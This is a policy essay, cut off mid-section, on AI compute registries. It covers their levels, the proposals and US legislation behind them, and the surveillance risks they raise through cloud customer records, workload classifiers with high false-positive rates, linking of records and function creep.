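# Centralised AI compute databases and the risk of their use for surveillance

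## What a registry of AI computation is, and who wants one

A compute registry is a database of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. "Compute" means processing power, measured in arithmetic operations or hours of chip use. The simplest registry lists which chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Wider versions also record who rents the chips and what the chips are computing. Many plans for governing AI need such records. A government that bans chip exports to a rival has to know where the chips went, and states that agree to limit the training of large models have to be able to check on each other.

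Someone could also use the same records against the people and firms listed in them. A government might use a registry to watch companies or universities it distrusts, an intruder might copy it, or an employee might sell its contents. Nobody has built a global registry, so for now any assessment of the danger has to rely on proposed designs and the history of other databases. But the danger is less remote than it was, because in December 2026 the US House of Representatives was preparing to vote on a defence bill that contains chip-tracking requirements.

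### Why compute can be counted

AI chips are processors that do many simple calculations at once. Most descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. A high-end chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the developer of a leading model needs thousands of them, wired together into a cluster that works as a single machine. Clusters sit in data centres, which supply power and cooling. Many developers own few or no chips and rent them from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or the AI specialist CoreWeave, sometimes by the hour, so a chip's owner and its user are often different parties. The job that a set of chips is running is called its workload. Workloads are mainly either training, in which a model learns from data, or inference, in which a finished model answers requests.

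Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that it is the one a regulator can get hold of. Data and algorithms are information. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a collection of some 250 billion web pages, and many of the ideas behind recent models appeared in published papers. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues attribute to compute four properties that follow more or less directly from that.

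AI compute is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas nobody can take back a file that has spread across the internet. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication depends on. A registry could therefore use reports from a handful of companies to record nearly every chip when it is made.

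Finally, compute is quantifiable. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its rated speed. Suppose it reaches 40 per cent of that in practice. A training run of 10^24 operations then needs 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 billion seconds of chip time. That is roughly 690,000 chip-hours, or 29 days on a thousand chips. Anyone who knows how many chips a cluster contains can work out the most training its operator could have done with it in a given month.

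A count of chips gives only an upper limit on the computation their owner can do. Sastry and colleagues write that computational power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which is fair for capacity but overstates how easily use can be measured. The same thousand chips might spend a month training one large model, serving a chatbot, or sitting half idle, and the count would be identical. The researchers also concede that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability needs, that some narrow but dangerous models need little compute, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. Much of the pressure to record more than ownership comes from the gap between what chips could do and what they are doing.

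### Four levels of registry

Proposals for a compute registry differ mostly in how much they would record. They fall into four levels, and each level in this table adds to the records of the one above it.

| Level | What it adds | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chips and owners | An identifier and type for each chip, its owner, its location | Chip designers, resellers, buyers |
| 2. Clusters | Which chips work together, at which site, with what total capacity | Data-centre operators |
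| 3. Cloud customers | Who rents the chips, how many and for how long | Cloud providers |
| 4. Workloads | Whether the chips are training or serving a model, how many operations they have done and, in the strongest versions, parts of the model itself | Cloud providers, users, the chips' own software |

A Level 1 entry changes when someone sells, moves or scraps a chip, which may happen only a few times in the chip's life. Level 2 matters because a thousand chips can train a large model more easily on one fast network than spread across a thousand offices. At Level 3 the cloud provider has to carry out a know-your-customer (KYC) check to establish who its customer really is. Banks do this already, and a US draft rule of 2024 proposed it for foreign cloud customers. Rentals can begin and end within an hour, so a Level 3 registry is more like a running log than a land register. It also covers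 different people, because anybody with a payment card can be a cloud customer, while the owners of large clusters are mostly companies and governments. Level 4 describes what people do with the computing power.

### Who would hold the records

In Sastry and colleagues' paper, an international AI chip registry is one of four ways for governments to see more of AI development. The others are estimating developers' capabilities from public information about their compute, requiring cloud providers and developers to report the compute they use for training, and monitoring workloads by methods that protect privacy. The registry is Level 1, while the other three reach into Levels 3 and 4. The paper's nineteen co-authors disagree about which of the options it describes, if any, would be desirable. An international registry implies a custodian that answers to several states, such as a treaty organisation.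 The paper lists threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and the concentration of power among the risks of the whole approach. The first guardrail it suggests is to exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI compute.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes something more drastic, a "pause button" that would give a standing ability to stop the training of models above a set size anywhere in the world. Its Global Compute Supply Registry is one of several traceability tools, alongside monitoring of key materials, chain-of-custody records for chips and KYC checks on buyers of compute. Together these tools span Levels 1 to 3. The paper takes the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models. Each has an international agency behind it, which suggests that a similar agency would hold the registry. Unlike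 the other proposals, the plan combines a registry with limits built into hardware, licences and possibly the remote shutdown of large clusters, so whoever gained control of the system could restrict computation as well as monitor it.

The most detailed proposal for how a registry would operate day to day is for a non-profit called OHGOOD (the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database). Under this proposal, the manufacturer gives each chip an identifier that is hard to remove or forge, ideally backed by a cryptographic key inside the chip, and sends the details to the registry. When a chip is sold, the buyer must confirm the sale, so that a seller can't claim to have sold chips it kept. Both parties go through a know-your-customer (KYC) check when they open an account, and companies must declare their true owners so that nobody can hide behind a shell company. Sales and rentals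 are reported to the registry within about seven days. The registry stops tracking chips that go to low-risk owners, such as gamers, but keeps a reference, such as the retailer's order number, which investigators could follow if a chip later turned up somewhere worrying.

OHGOOD would begin at Level 1, with rentals from Level 3. Possible later additions include the exact data centre that houses each chip, how hard the chips are working, and snapshots of models in training. The non-profit itself would be the custodian, unlike in the nuclear precedent, where member states keep the accounts of nuclear material and share data with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The proposal lists several possible access rules: each state could see only the chips on its own territory, all treaty members could see everything, vetted organisations could apply for access, or the whole register could be public.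 It recommends starting with a fully public register. Insiders would then have no secret data to sell, but everyone could see where the chips are.

The widest of these schemes is a draft treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce this, the coalition would operate a Level 4 system, in which it would locate existing chips, bring them together in monitored facilities, track each new chip from production and check what all of them are running, beginning with whether each is doing training or inference. Intelligence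 and police agencies would find the existing chips by combining information from supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power consumption data, challenge inspections and whistleblowers.

A technical body would coordinate verification under an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Because the two countries do not trust each other, the draft also gives special support to each one's own efforts to verify compliance. The two governments, as well as the technical body, would therefore probably hold much of the information. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but judge this risk smaller than the risk of having no agreement.

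Thresholds decide how many people end up in a registry, and proposals that use similar terms set very different ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite one figure from regulatory proposals, a cluster capacity of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at rated speed, so only the largest sites in the world would qualify. Ten H100s could reach the treaty's lower threshold of 10^22 total operations in 29 days, on the same assumptions as before. A registry based on the first figure could be a short list of very large companies, while one based on the second would have to include machines that a university department or a small firm can afford.

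### What public bodies record today

Some public bodies already hold part of the information in Levels 1 and 2, for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. Under the European Union's energy-efficiency law, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power report each year to a European database. Each entry identifies the site, its location and its operator, and gives its energy and water use, but does not list the chips inside or include any information about customers.

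China's industry ministry publishes totals for national computing capacity. In 2025 it issued a plan to give public computing resources standard identifiers, so that users can find and buy spare capacity. The plan's purpose is to use hardware efficiently, but the identifiers would also help anyone who later wanted to start a register of clusters.

The United States comes closest to Level 1, through export control. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to send advanced AI chips to many destinations, and the application specifies where the chips are going and who will use them. It records only what is intended at the time of the application, so if the chips later move, BIS has to find out some other way.

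### The smuggling problem

Current demand for tracking comes mainly from the fact that AI chips are not always where they are licensed to be. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

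CSET reports this figure as one estimate among others, and Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviews, explains why all such figures are uncertain. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes set a minimum. Any estimate above that comes from statistical models that must assume what share of smuggling goes undetected, and the result changes greatly depending on whether that share is 50 or 90 per cent. The trade certainly exists. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that computers containing his company's chips are reaching China illegally, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

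Feldgoise's account of smuggling methods also suggests limits to how detectable compute is. Most AI chips that American companies sell abroad never pass through the United States, because they are made elsewhere. A chip may go from its designer to a server manufacturer, then to a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it can be diverted at each sale. BIS works from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and inspections abroad, and has caught some of the smuggling rings. Crates of servers can evidently be hidden, even if a giant cluster may be hard to hide, so a registry that began with a perfect list from the manufacturer would start to become inaccurate at the first dishonest resale.

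### The Chip Security Act

The main American response is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025. The original text, archived in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that no advanced AI chip go abroad without some means of verifying its location. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

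The most important clause for a registry, under the heading of enforcement authority, allows but does not require the Secretary of Commerce to keep a record of the chips that the act covers, including "the location and current end-user of each such product", and to make licence holders supply the information. If Commerce used this power in full, one government would hold a Level 1 register of American-controlled AI chips across most of the world. The act does not define "end-user". In ordinary export practice it means the organisation that receives and operates the goods, which for a cloud company would be the company itself. A broader reading that included the company's customers would raise the record to Level 3. The original text also does not limit how long Commerce may keep the record or which other agencies may consult it. Its one instruction on privacy, to "prioritize confidentiality",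 concerns the additional security mechanisms that Commerce might later require in chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) presents the bill purely as a measure against smuggling and espionage. The revision is gentler on industry. Rehman, a critic who disclaims any legal experience but quotes the text at length, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the deadline for the first mechanisms went from 180 days to a year, and that Commerce now "may" require later improvements where the original said "shall". Exporters may also no longer need location technology in the chip, since Commerce can accept other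 methods, including periodic on-site audits.

According to Rehman, after these changes section 6(c) of the committee version still allows, but does not require, Commerce to record where each advanced chip sold abroad is and who is using it. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify an AI treaty. The argument is sensible, but it is also an early case of someone valuing the record for a purpose other than the one in the bill.

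The duty to supply information grew as well. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate of the committee version, finds that firms that need no licence would have to answer Commerce's requests if they take part in producing, selling or transferring the chips. The original bill placed that duty only on licence holders. The office expects the information to be readily available and the whole act to require ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. If that is right, cost would not be a major obstacle to such a record.

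In June 2026 Huizenga offered a further version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It keeps the optional record and specifies that anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer of an exported chip must contribute to it. The amendment is also more restrained in two ways. It drops the 2025 text's instruction that Commerce study "workload verification methods", a step towards Level 4, although it leaves room for any other method that the Secretary considers appropriate against unauthorised use. It also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States or to demand a kill switch. However, it does not prohibit the Secretary from doing either, and a reader worried about surveillance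 at home would want a prohibition.

Opponents have focused on feasibility and trade. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but by early December it was requiring many of its foreign cloud customers to install its own monitoring software. China's government has also denounced the act and two companion measures, according to Chow's July 2026 report, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

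None of this is law yet. Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the three measures to the defence bill, which Faisal notes Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within the week. Neither their report nor Faisal's summary of the act mentions the record of locations and end users, so it is unclear from the press coverage whether that clause is still in the bill. Shepardson and Freifeld also report a provision that would oblige Commerce to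 require a licence for remote access to AI chips. A licence application has to name an applicant and, usually, a user, so even without the clause on locations and end users, the bill could give Commerce a file on some of the world's cloud customers, which is Level 3 information.

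## What the records would reveal

A list of chips and buildings is poorly suited to surveillance. How much the holder of a compute database could learn depends on how far up the four levels its records go and what other records the holder can combine with them.

### Chips, owners and clusters

Most Level 1 entries would concern companies, and the secrets in them would be commercial. If a start-up took delivery of 20,000 H100s at an unannounced site, a competitor with access to the register would know about the project months before any product appeared. If the start-up sold half the chips a year later, the competitor could guess that it was short of money. Governments have more to lose, because a hostile state could use the register to locate another country's computing capacity, possibly including laboratories that work for that country's armed forces. The addresses would be as useful for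 planning sabotage as for carrying out inspections.

Level 2 lets a reader estimate what an owner's chips could do. On the earlier assumption that an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its rated speed, 20,000 of them on one fast network perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second. They could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about two weeks, and one of 10^26 in about five months. As Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A rival could therefore estimate how soon the start-up might have such a model, but not whether it was training one.

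Private individuals hardly appear at these two levels, as long as the register leaves out small owners. But OHGOOD would keep a reference even for low-risk buyers. A journalist who bought a powerful card to transcribe interviews at home, and so keep the recordings away from cloud companies, would still leave a traceable record of the purchase.

### Cloud customers and the draft rule of 2024

The most concrete list of what a Level 3 record might contain comes from an American proposal that has not taken effect. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule of 29 January that year, would have made American cloud providers and their foreign resellers run customer identification programmes. Each programme had to collect, at a minimum:

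- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment for the account
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer used or administered the account.

An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection, and it usually reveals a rough location and often the network's owner, such as an employer or a university. The law firm Steptoe notes in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* that providers would also have recorded the date and time of access, and that the identity rules for banks do not require IP addresses or the source of payment. These additions are the most revealing part of the list. A year of addresses and times shows when a person works and travels, and two accounts that keep appearing at the same address probably belong to colleagues. The source of payment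 may reveal who funds a newspaper or a campaign group.

The records would have identified the people behind corporate customers. The draft would have required providers to collect the same details for each beneficial owner, defined as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it.

The draft also covered much more than AI. BIS aimed it mainly at foreign hackers, who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. The identity checks therefore applied however little computing a customer used, and they covered free trials, small virtual servers and proxy services, which pass a user's traffic through another computer. People also use these products to publish or read websites that their country would block. The checks would have applied to a dissident abroad who rented a small server, even if they had never trained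 a model.

Under the draft, providers would have had to verify only foreign customers, but they would have needed the basic details of every applicant to work out who was foreign. They would have kept the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, so that law enforcement could obtain them. However, the draft left out national identification numbers, because BIS thought checking them would be too burdensome, and it limited access to staff with a need to know. BIS also asked for views on whether providers should securely delete data on accounts that turned out to be purely American.

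Most of this information would have stayed with the providers. But if a provider knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer was training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, it would have had to report the training run and the customer's details to the Commerce Department. According to an analysis in Lawfare, this could give the administration a unique view of who was using American clouds to train advanced AI, and allies as well as adversaries might object. A foreign ministry with a sensitive project would have had to assume that the US government knew the project existed, who was paying for it and which networks its staff worked from.

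Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a law-review article that also raises constitutional objections, shows that the reporting duty depended on a model's capabilities as well as its size. A provider can read the size of a job off its own meters, but to judge capabilities it might have to look at the customer's training data or the model itself. So although the rule began with names and addresses, it could have pushed providers into Level 4, a consequence its wording obscured.

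Consultation on the draft closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists no later step. The new administration revoked the executive order behind the training reports in January 2025. The basic identity checks rested on a separate order, which President Trump had signed in January 2021. But in the spring of 2026, a contributor from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that cloud providers had "no binding obligation to verify their customers".

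The rule in force in the United States is narrower. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips since 19 November 2026 if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of them. Operators near the threshold now have a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers, but the rule does not affect someone renting a single small server.

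### Is a customer file surveillance?

The think-tank contributor to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, wants a full know-your-customer regime and denies that it would amount to surveillance. The contributor argues that the government would not see the private content of anyone's work and that banks already collect and report similar information. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, was among the opponents of the 2024 draft. It predicted that the draft would harm users around the world who value the security of their personal and commercial data.

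The contributor is right about content, since none of the fields in the draft rule contains anyone's code. Such a rule would also create less new data than its critics sometimes imply. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compared the privacy policies of large and small providers and found that they typically collect everything on the draft's list and more, including government identity documents, the language of the customer's device and cookies that describe websites the customer visited earlier. Providers use this information for billing, marketing and catching fraud, and they hand some of it over when a government makes an enforceable request.

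Surveillance has never depended on content alone. Somebody who wants to know which exiles run an opposition website needs the name on the account, the card that paid for it and the IP address of the last login. A mandatory regime would change who can get these details, and how reliably. Providers now differ in what they collect, and customers can give false information. Requiring all providers to collect the same minimum data, verify it and keep it for a fixed period would make the records more complete and much easier to search across companies.

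### What the machines log

Cloud providers also measure their machines, and Level 4 draws on these measurements. Heim and colleagues sort them by how closely they relate to the customer's work. Billing systems record the type and number of chips and the hours of use. For maintenance, providers record the power a cluster draws and the traffic between its computers. Some also log how busy each chip's processing cores are and how heavily it uses its memory. Providers generally can't inspect or keep a customer's code, training data or the settings of a training run, because they designed their services to prevent it.

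An observer can infer something about a customer's work from the billing record alone. The customer is probably training a large model if they rent tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for three months, and certainly isn't if they rent eight chips for an afternoon.

More detailed inferences depend on each kind of work leaving a distinct pattern. According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run keeps many chips at a fairly constant load. The computers exchange data in regular patterns that depend on how the developer has divided the model among them, and little traffic goes to or from the internet. A model that serves the public receives requests and sends back answers, so its outside traffic is heavier and its load tends to rise and fall with users' daily activity.

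To automate the judgement, a provider would first run known jobs on its own hardware and record measurements from each. It would then use these to train a classifier, a program that learns which measurements go with which kind of job, and apply it to customers' jobs. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declaration with the classifier's result, and following up where the result is uncertain.

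Supporters of this approach usually cite a classifier accuracy of 95 per cent. Tang and colleagues collected chip-level measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Weiss and colleagues trained classifiers on the data, and Heim and colleagues report that these reached 95 per cent accuracy "at distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures", or basic model designs. Ansari describes the result as identifying AI training across ten architectures, which is not quite the same task. If the classifiers could tell one architecture from another, measurements of a chip's activity reveal something about a developer's design as well as the fact that training is under way. Neither description matches what a regulator would want, which is to pick out a few very large training runs from everything else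 on a commercial cloud.

The test conditions also favoured the classifiers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that in most of this research the investigators produced the labelled jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers would use, and on only a few hardware set-ups. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who disguise their work, and that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers. A customer can hardly falsify the number of chips on the bill, but can alter the pattern of activity by accepting some loss of speed.

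Power consumption is a possible substitute because an outsider can measure it without the provider's help. Some researchers have classified scientific computing jobs from power data alone, with accuracy similar to the Supercloud result. Power data for a whole building is much less detailed. Ansari reports that BLOOM, an openly published language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, less than a third of the level at which a data centre has to report to the European energy database. Climate simulation and financial modelling can have power use similar to that of AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection misclassifies them as such.

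More detailed measurements are available inside the chip. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and the traffic between chips. One promising signal is the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, since AI models consist largely of such steps. Nvidia added the counters for debugging, and Ansari warns that someone could tamper with them through the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The counters are therefore weak evidence against a determined cheat, but they would work much better against a customer who did not know anyone was reading them.

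Heim and colleagues concede in a note that analysing some of this metadata could expose details of the customer's data, but they claim more broadly that providers can establish the type and size of a job without seeing anything confidential. However, the type and size may themselves be confidential. For example, a drug company that moves from small experiments to one enormous run has probably found something it considers promising.

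### Why most flags would be wrong

Even if the classifier remained 95 per cent accurate in a commercial cloud, it would produce many more false alarms than one might expect. If a provider handled 100,000 jobs, of which 1 per cent were large training runs, and the classifier were right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of job, it would correctly flag 950 large training runs and wrongly flag 4,950 other jobs.

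| | Flagged as large training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| All other jobs | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,900 flags, or 16 per cent, are correct. The other 4,950 fall on customers running ordinary jobs. These jobs outnumber the training runs by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the runs. If large runs made up 0.1 per cent of jobs, fewer than 2 flags in 100 would be correct.

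The harm to an innocent customer depends on what follows a flag. A polite email asking what the job was for does little harm. But Heim and colleagues also mention the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer or its owners. They recognise that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a false positive could end in a report to a regulator. The errors would also probably affect the same customers repeatedly. A climate scientist whose simulations resemble AI training would be flagged month after month, and after a year an official might see a suspicious history, even though the flags came only from an unusual kind of physics.

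The customers the system is meant to catch have the most reason to disguise their work. Bank clients who want to avoid reports break a large payment into small ones, and a developer could split up a training run in a similar way. Evasion would push the number of correct flags below 950 without reducing the 4,950 false ones.

A provider can reduce false accusations by running a second test on everyone the first test flagged. If the second test were also 95 per cent accurate, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 900 real training runs and 250 other jobs would remain flagged, so 78 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. Repeating the same measurements wouldn't help, because a climate simulation that looked like training the first time would look like it again. The second test needs different evidence, such as an interview or a look at the code, which means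 inspecting people more closely.

The provider could instead use the billing record first to exclude every job too small to matter, as Heim and colleagues recommend. If this leaves 2,000 jobs, half of them large training runs, the same classifier raises 950 correct flags and 50 false ones. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the provider no longer runs it on 98,000 jobs that could not have been large training runs. A high size threshold therefore keeps most small customers out of the detailed records and also spares them false alarms.

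### Joining harmless tables

Registry proposals often leave names out of the more detailed records. This protects people less than it appears to, because a pattern of use can be as distinctive as a name.

Suppose a regulator holds a table of 10,000 cloud accounts, identified only by number, that records how many chips each account used, the week it started and how long the project lasted. A university separately publishes a list of research grants, which contains nothing private. One grant is for a named historian to use 64 chips for eleven weeks from early March to search an archive of police photographs. If only one account in the table used about 64 chips for eleven weeks from the first week of March, that account is the historian's, and anything else on file under that number can be linked to the historian by name.

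Unique matches of this kind would be common. Sorting accounts into 20 bands by number of chips, 52 starting weeks and 30 possible lengths gives 31,200 combinations. If 10,000 accounts were spread evenly across them, about 73 per cent would have a combination to themselves. Real customers cluster around popular choices, so fewer ordinary projects would be unique, but unusual projects would still stand out, and these are usually the ones that interest investigators.

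Reuters journalists discovered without any registry that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, was using restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. They found this by combing through Chinese procurement documents. An article in Issues in Science and Technology cites the case to show how little the American government knows about its own cloud industry. That is a fair reading, but the case also shows how much an outsider can learn about a cloud customer from documents published for another reason. With the provider's logs as well, the journalists could have learned when the university's staff logged in and from where.

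A central registry would make it routine to join records from different sources. A chip's identifier links its owner to the data centre, the data centre's records link the chip to a customer, and the customer's account links to a workload. Verifiers want these links. Heim and colleagues call it crucial to standardise and combine reports from different providers, since a developer could otherwise escape notice by dividing a training run among several clouds. Combining reports would also let the registry's holder follow a person from one provider to the next, and no setting of the system could prevent this while still letting the registry catch the developer.

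### Does industrial scale protect people?

Supporters of compute governance make the serious counterargument that the records would hardly affect ordinary people. By one estimate, AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all the chips manufactured in 2022, a total that includes the chips in phones, cars and washing machines. In 2024, a training run at 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 American executive order, cost roughly $100 million. Heim and colleagues note that customers who work on such a scale are by definition few. A register of organisations that can spend that much on one computation would contain very little personal information.

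The reply is largely right about records at that threshold. They would still contain some personal data about owners and system administrators, but a government that wanted to watch dissidents would find better material almost anywhere else. Both figures are out of date, though, because production of AI chips has grown greatly since 2022. The estimate also counted chips rather than the people whose privacy is at stake, and one rented chip may serve dozens of customers in a month.

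The cost of a run large enough to be covered depends almost entirely on where the threshold is set. Under the report's usual assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours, so a cost of $100 million works out at about $1.44 per chip-hour. At that price, a run at the European threshold of 10^25 costs $10 million, which still limits it to companies. A run of 10^24 costs $1 million. At 10^22, where the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues begins to require approval and monitoring, a run costs about $10,000, which a graduate student with a modest grant can afford.

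Regulators have reasons both to raise compute thresholds and to lower them. Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading models had been doubling about every six months, so a fixed threshold has to rise if it is to keep singling out the largest developers. Some researchers have proposed raising the European one to 10^26 operations. But better algorithms reduce the computing that a given capability requires. If a dangerous capability that needed 10^26 operations one year needs 10^25 two years later, a regulator concerned with that capability has to lower the threshold, and each reduction brings in smaller organisations. The argument that the records would cover few organisations therefore holds only while the threshold stays high enough, and nobody who relies on it can promise where the threshold will be in ten years. A regulator could limit the effect by recording less about these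 smaller organisations. In one proposal that Ansari describes, providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at code or data.

Recording how people use models, as well as how developers train them, would be a larger change. There are reasons to do so, since a finished model can do harm however it was made, and Heim and colleagues list the unauthorised deployment of models at scale among the violations that providers might detect. Their plan leaves out services that offer ready-made models, such as chatbots, but they add that the same methods could help governments that wanted to regulate those too.

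A cloud provider that rents chips to a chatbot company sees mainly totals, such as how many copies of the model are running and how fast they produce text. The chatbot company's own records show who the individual users are, what they asked and when. A registry would need those records to identify who was using a model and for what. It would then cover patients asking about symptoms, employees drafting complaints about their managers and reporters checking a leaked document, instead of a few hundred developers. False alarms would also increase, because the size threshold that had limited them would no longer apply. A classifier with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would wrongly flag half a million of every ten million harmless users it examined.

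## How registries come to be used for other ends

A verifier, the body that checks whether chip owners follow the rules, could draw all of these inferences for honest reasons, but anyone who took its place could draw them too. A registry is captured when control of it passes, lawfully or not, to someone who uses it against its stated purpose. This can happen in a day, if an army invades, or over twenty years, as one agency after another finds a respectable reason to consult the registry. The slow kind is usually called function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes other than its original one.

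### Why capture seems likely

The general case against central registries is older than AI, and it runs in four steps.

1. Collecting the data is the costly part. Somebody has to pass a law, set up an office, design the forms and get thousands of people to fill them in.
2. Once the data exist, a new use costs little, often no more than a letter or a query.
3. The people in charge change, through elections, wars or ordinary promotions, while the data and the ways of reaching them stay in place.
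4. Given enough time, the registry will therefore come under someone who wants to misuse it, and that person can skip the costly part.

In Rwanda, population records outlasted the colonial government that kept them. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes how Belgian officials in the 1930s used the population register to fix people's identity as Hutu or Tutsi, at first to favour the Tutsis. The Belgians switched their support to the Hutus in 1959, and Rwanda became independent in 1962, but local offices kept recording residents by ethnicity throughout. They were still sending lists to the capital in April 1994, when the organisers of the genocide used the system to help plan the killing.

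Even a small annual risk of capture adds up if it never falls to zero. If the chance were 2 per cent each year, for example, the cumulative chance would be 33 per cent over twenty years and 55 per cent over forty. The 2 per cent is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real figure.

Chip records go out of date much faster than records about people, though. A family's ethnicity stays the same for generations, whereas owners may replace AI chips after about five years. Most entries in a chip register copied in 2027 would be out of date by 2033. The duty to report would remain, however, and would keep supplying new entries to whoever was in charge of the registry.

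The argument depends mostly on the claim that putting a registry to new uses takes little work. If misusing a registry took as much work as building one, a hostile government would gain nothing from an existing one. A registry therefore adds danger to the extent that it saves such a government work it would otherwise have to do.

A Level 1 registry within the United States would save an abuser little work. A few chip designers and server manufacturers already have most of the sales records, and an administration that wanted to misuse them could demand them from those companies. A registry at Level 3 or 4 would save much more work, because those records are spread across many cloud providers in different formats. An international registry would also save a lot, because a government could use it to read about chips in countries whose companies it has no power to question. The registries that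 are most useful to verifiers would therefore also save an abuser the most work.

### Conquest: the Dutch population register

In the 1930s the Netherlands was building one of the most complete population registers in Europe. The head of its statistics office, H. W. Methorst, promised a system that would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and help both local officials and social researchers. Methorst and Lentz (1936) described it in a German statistical journal, in *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands*, four years before Germany invaded the country.

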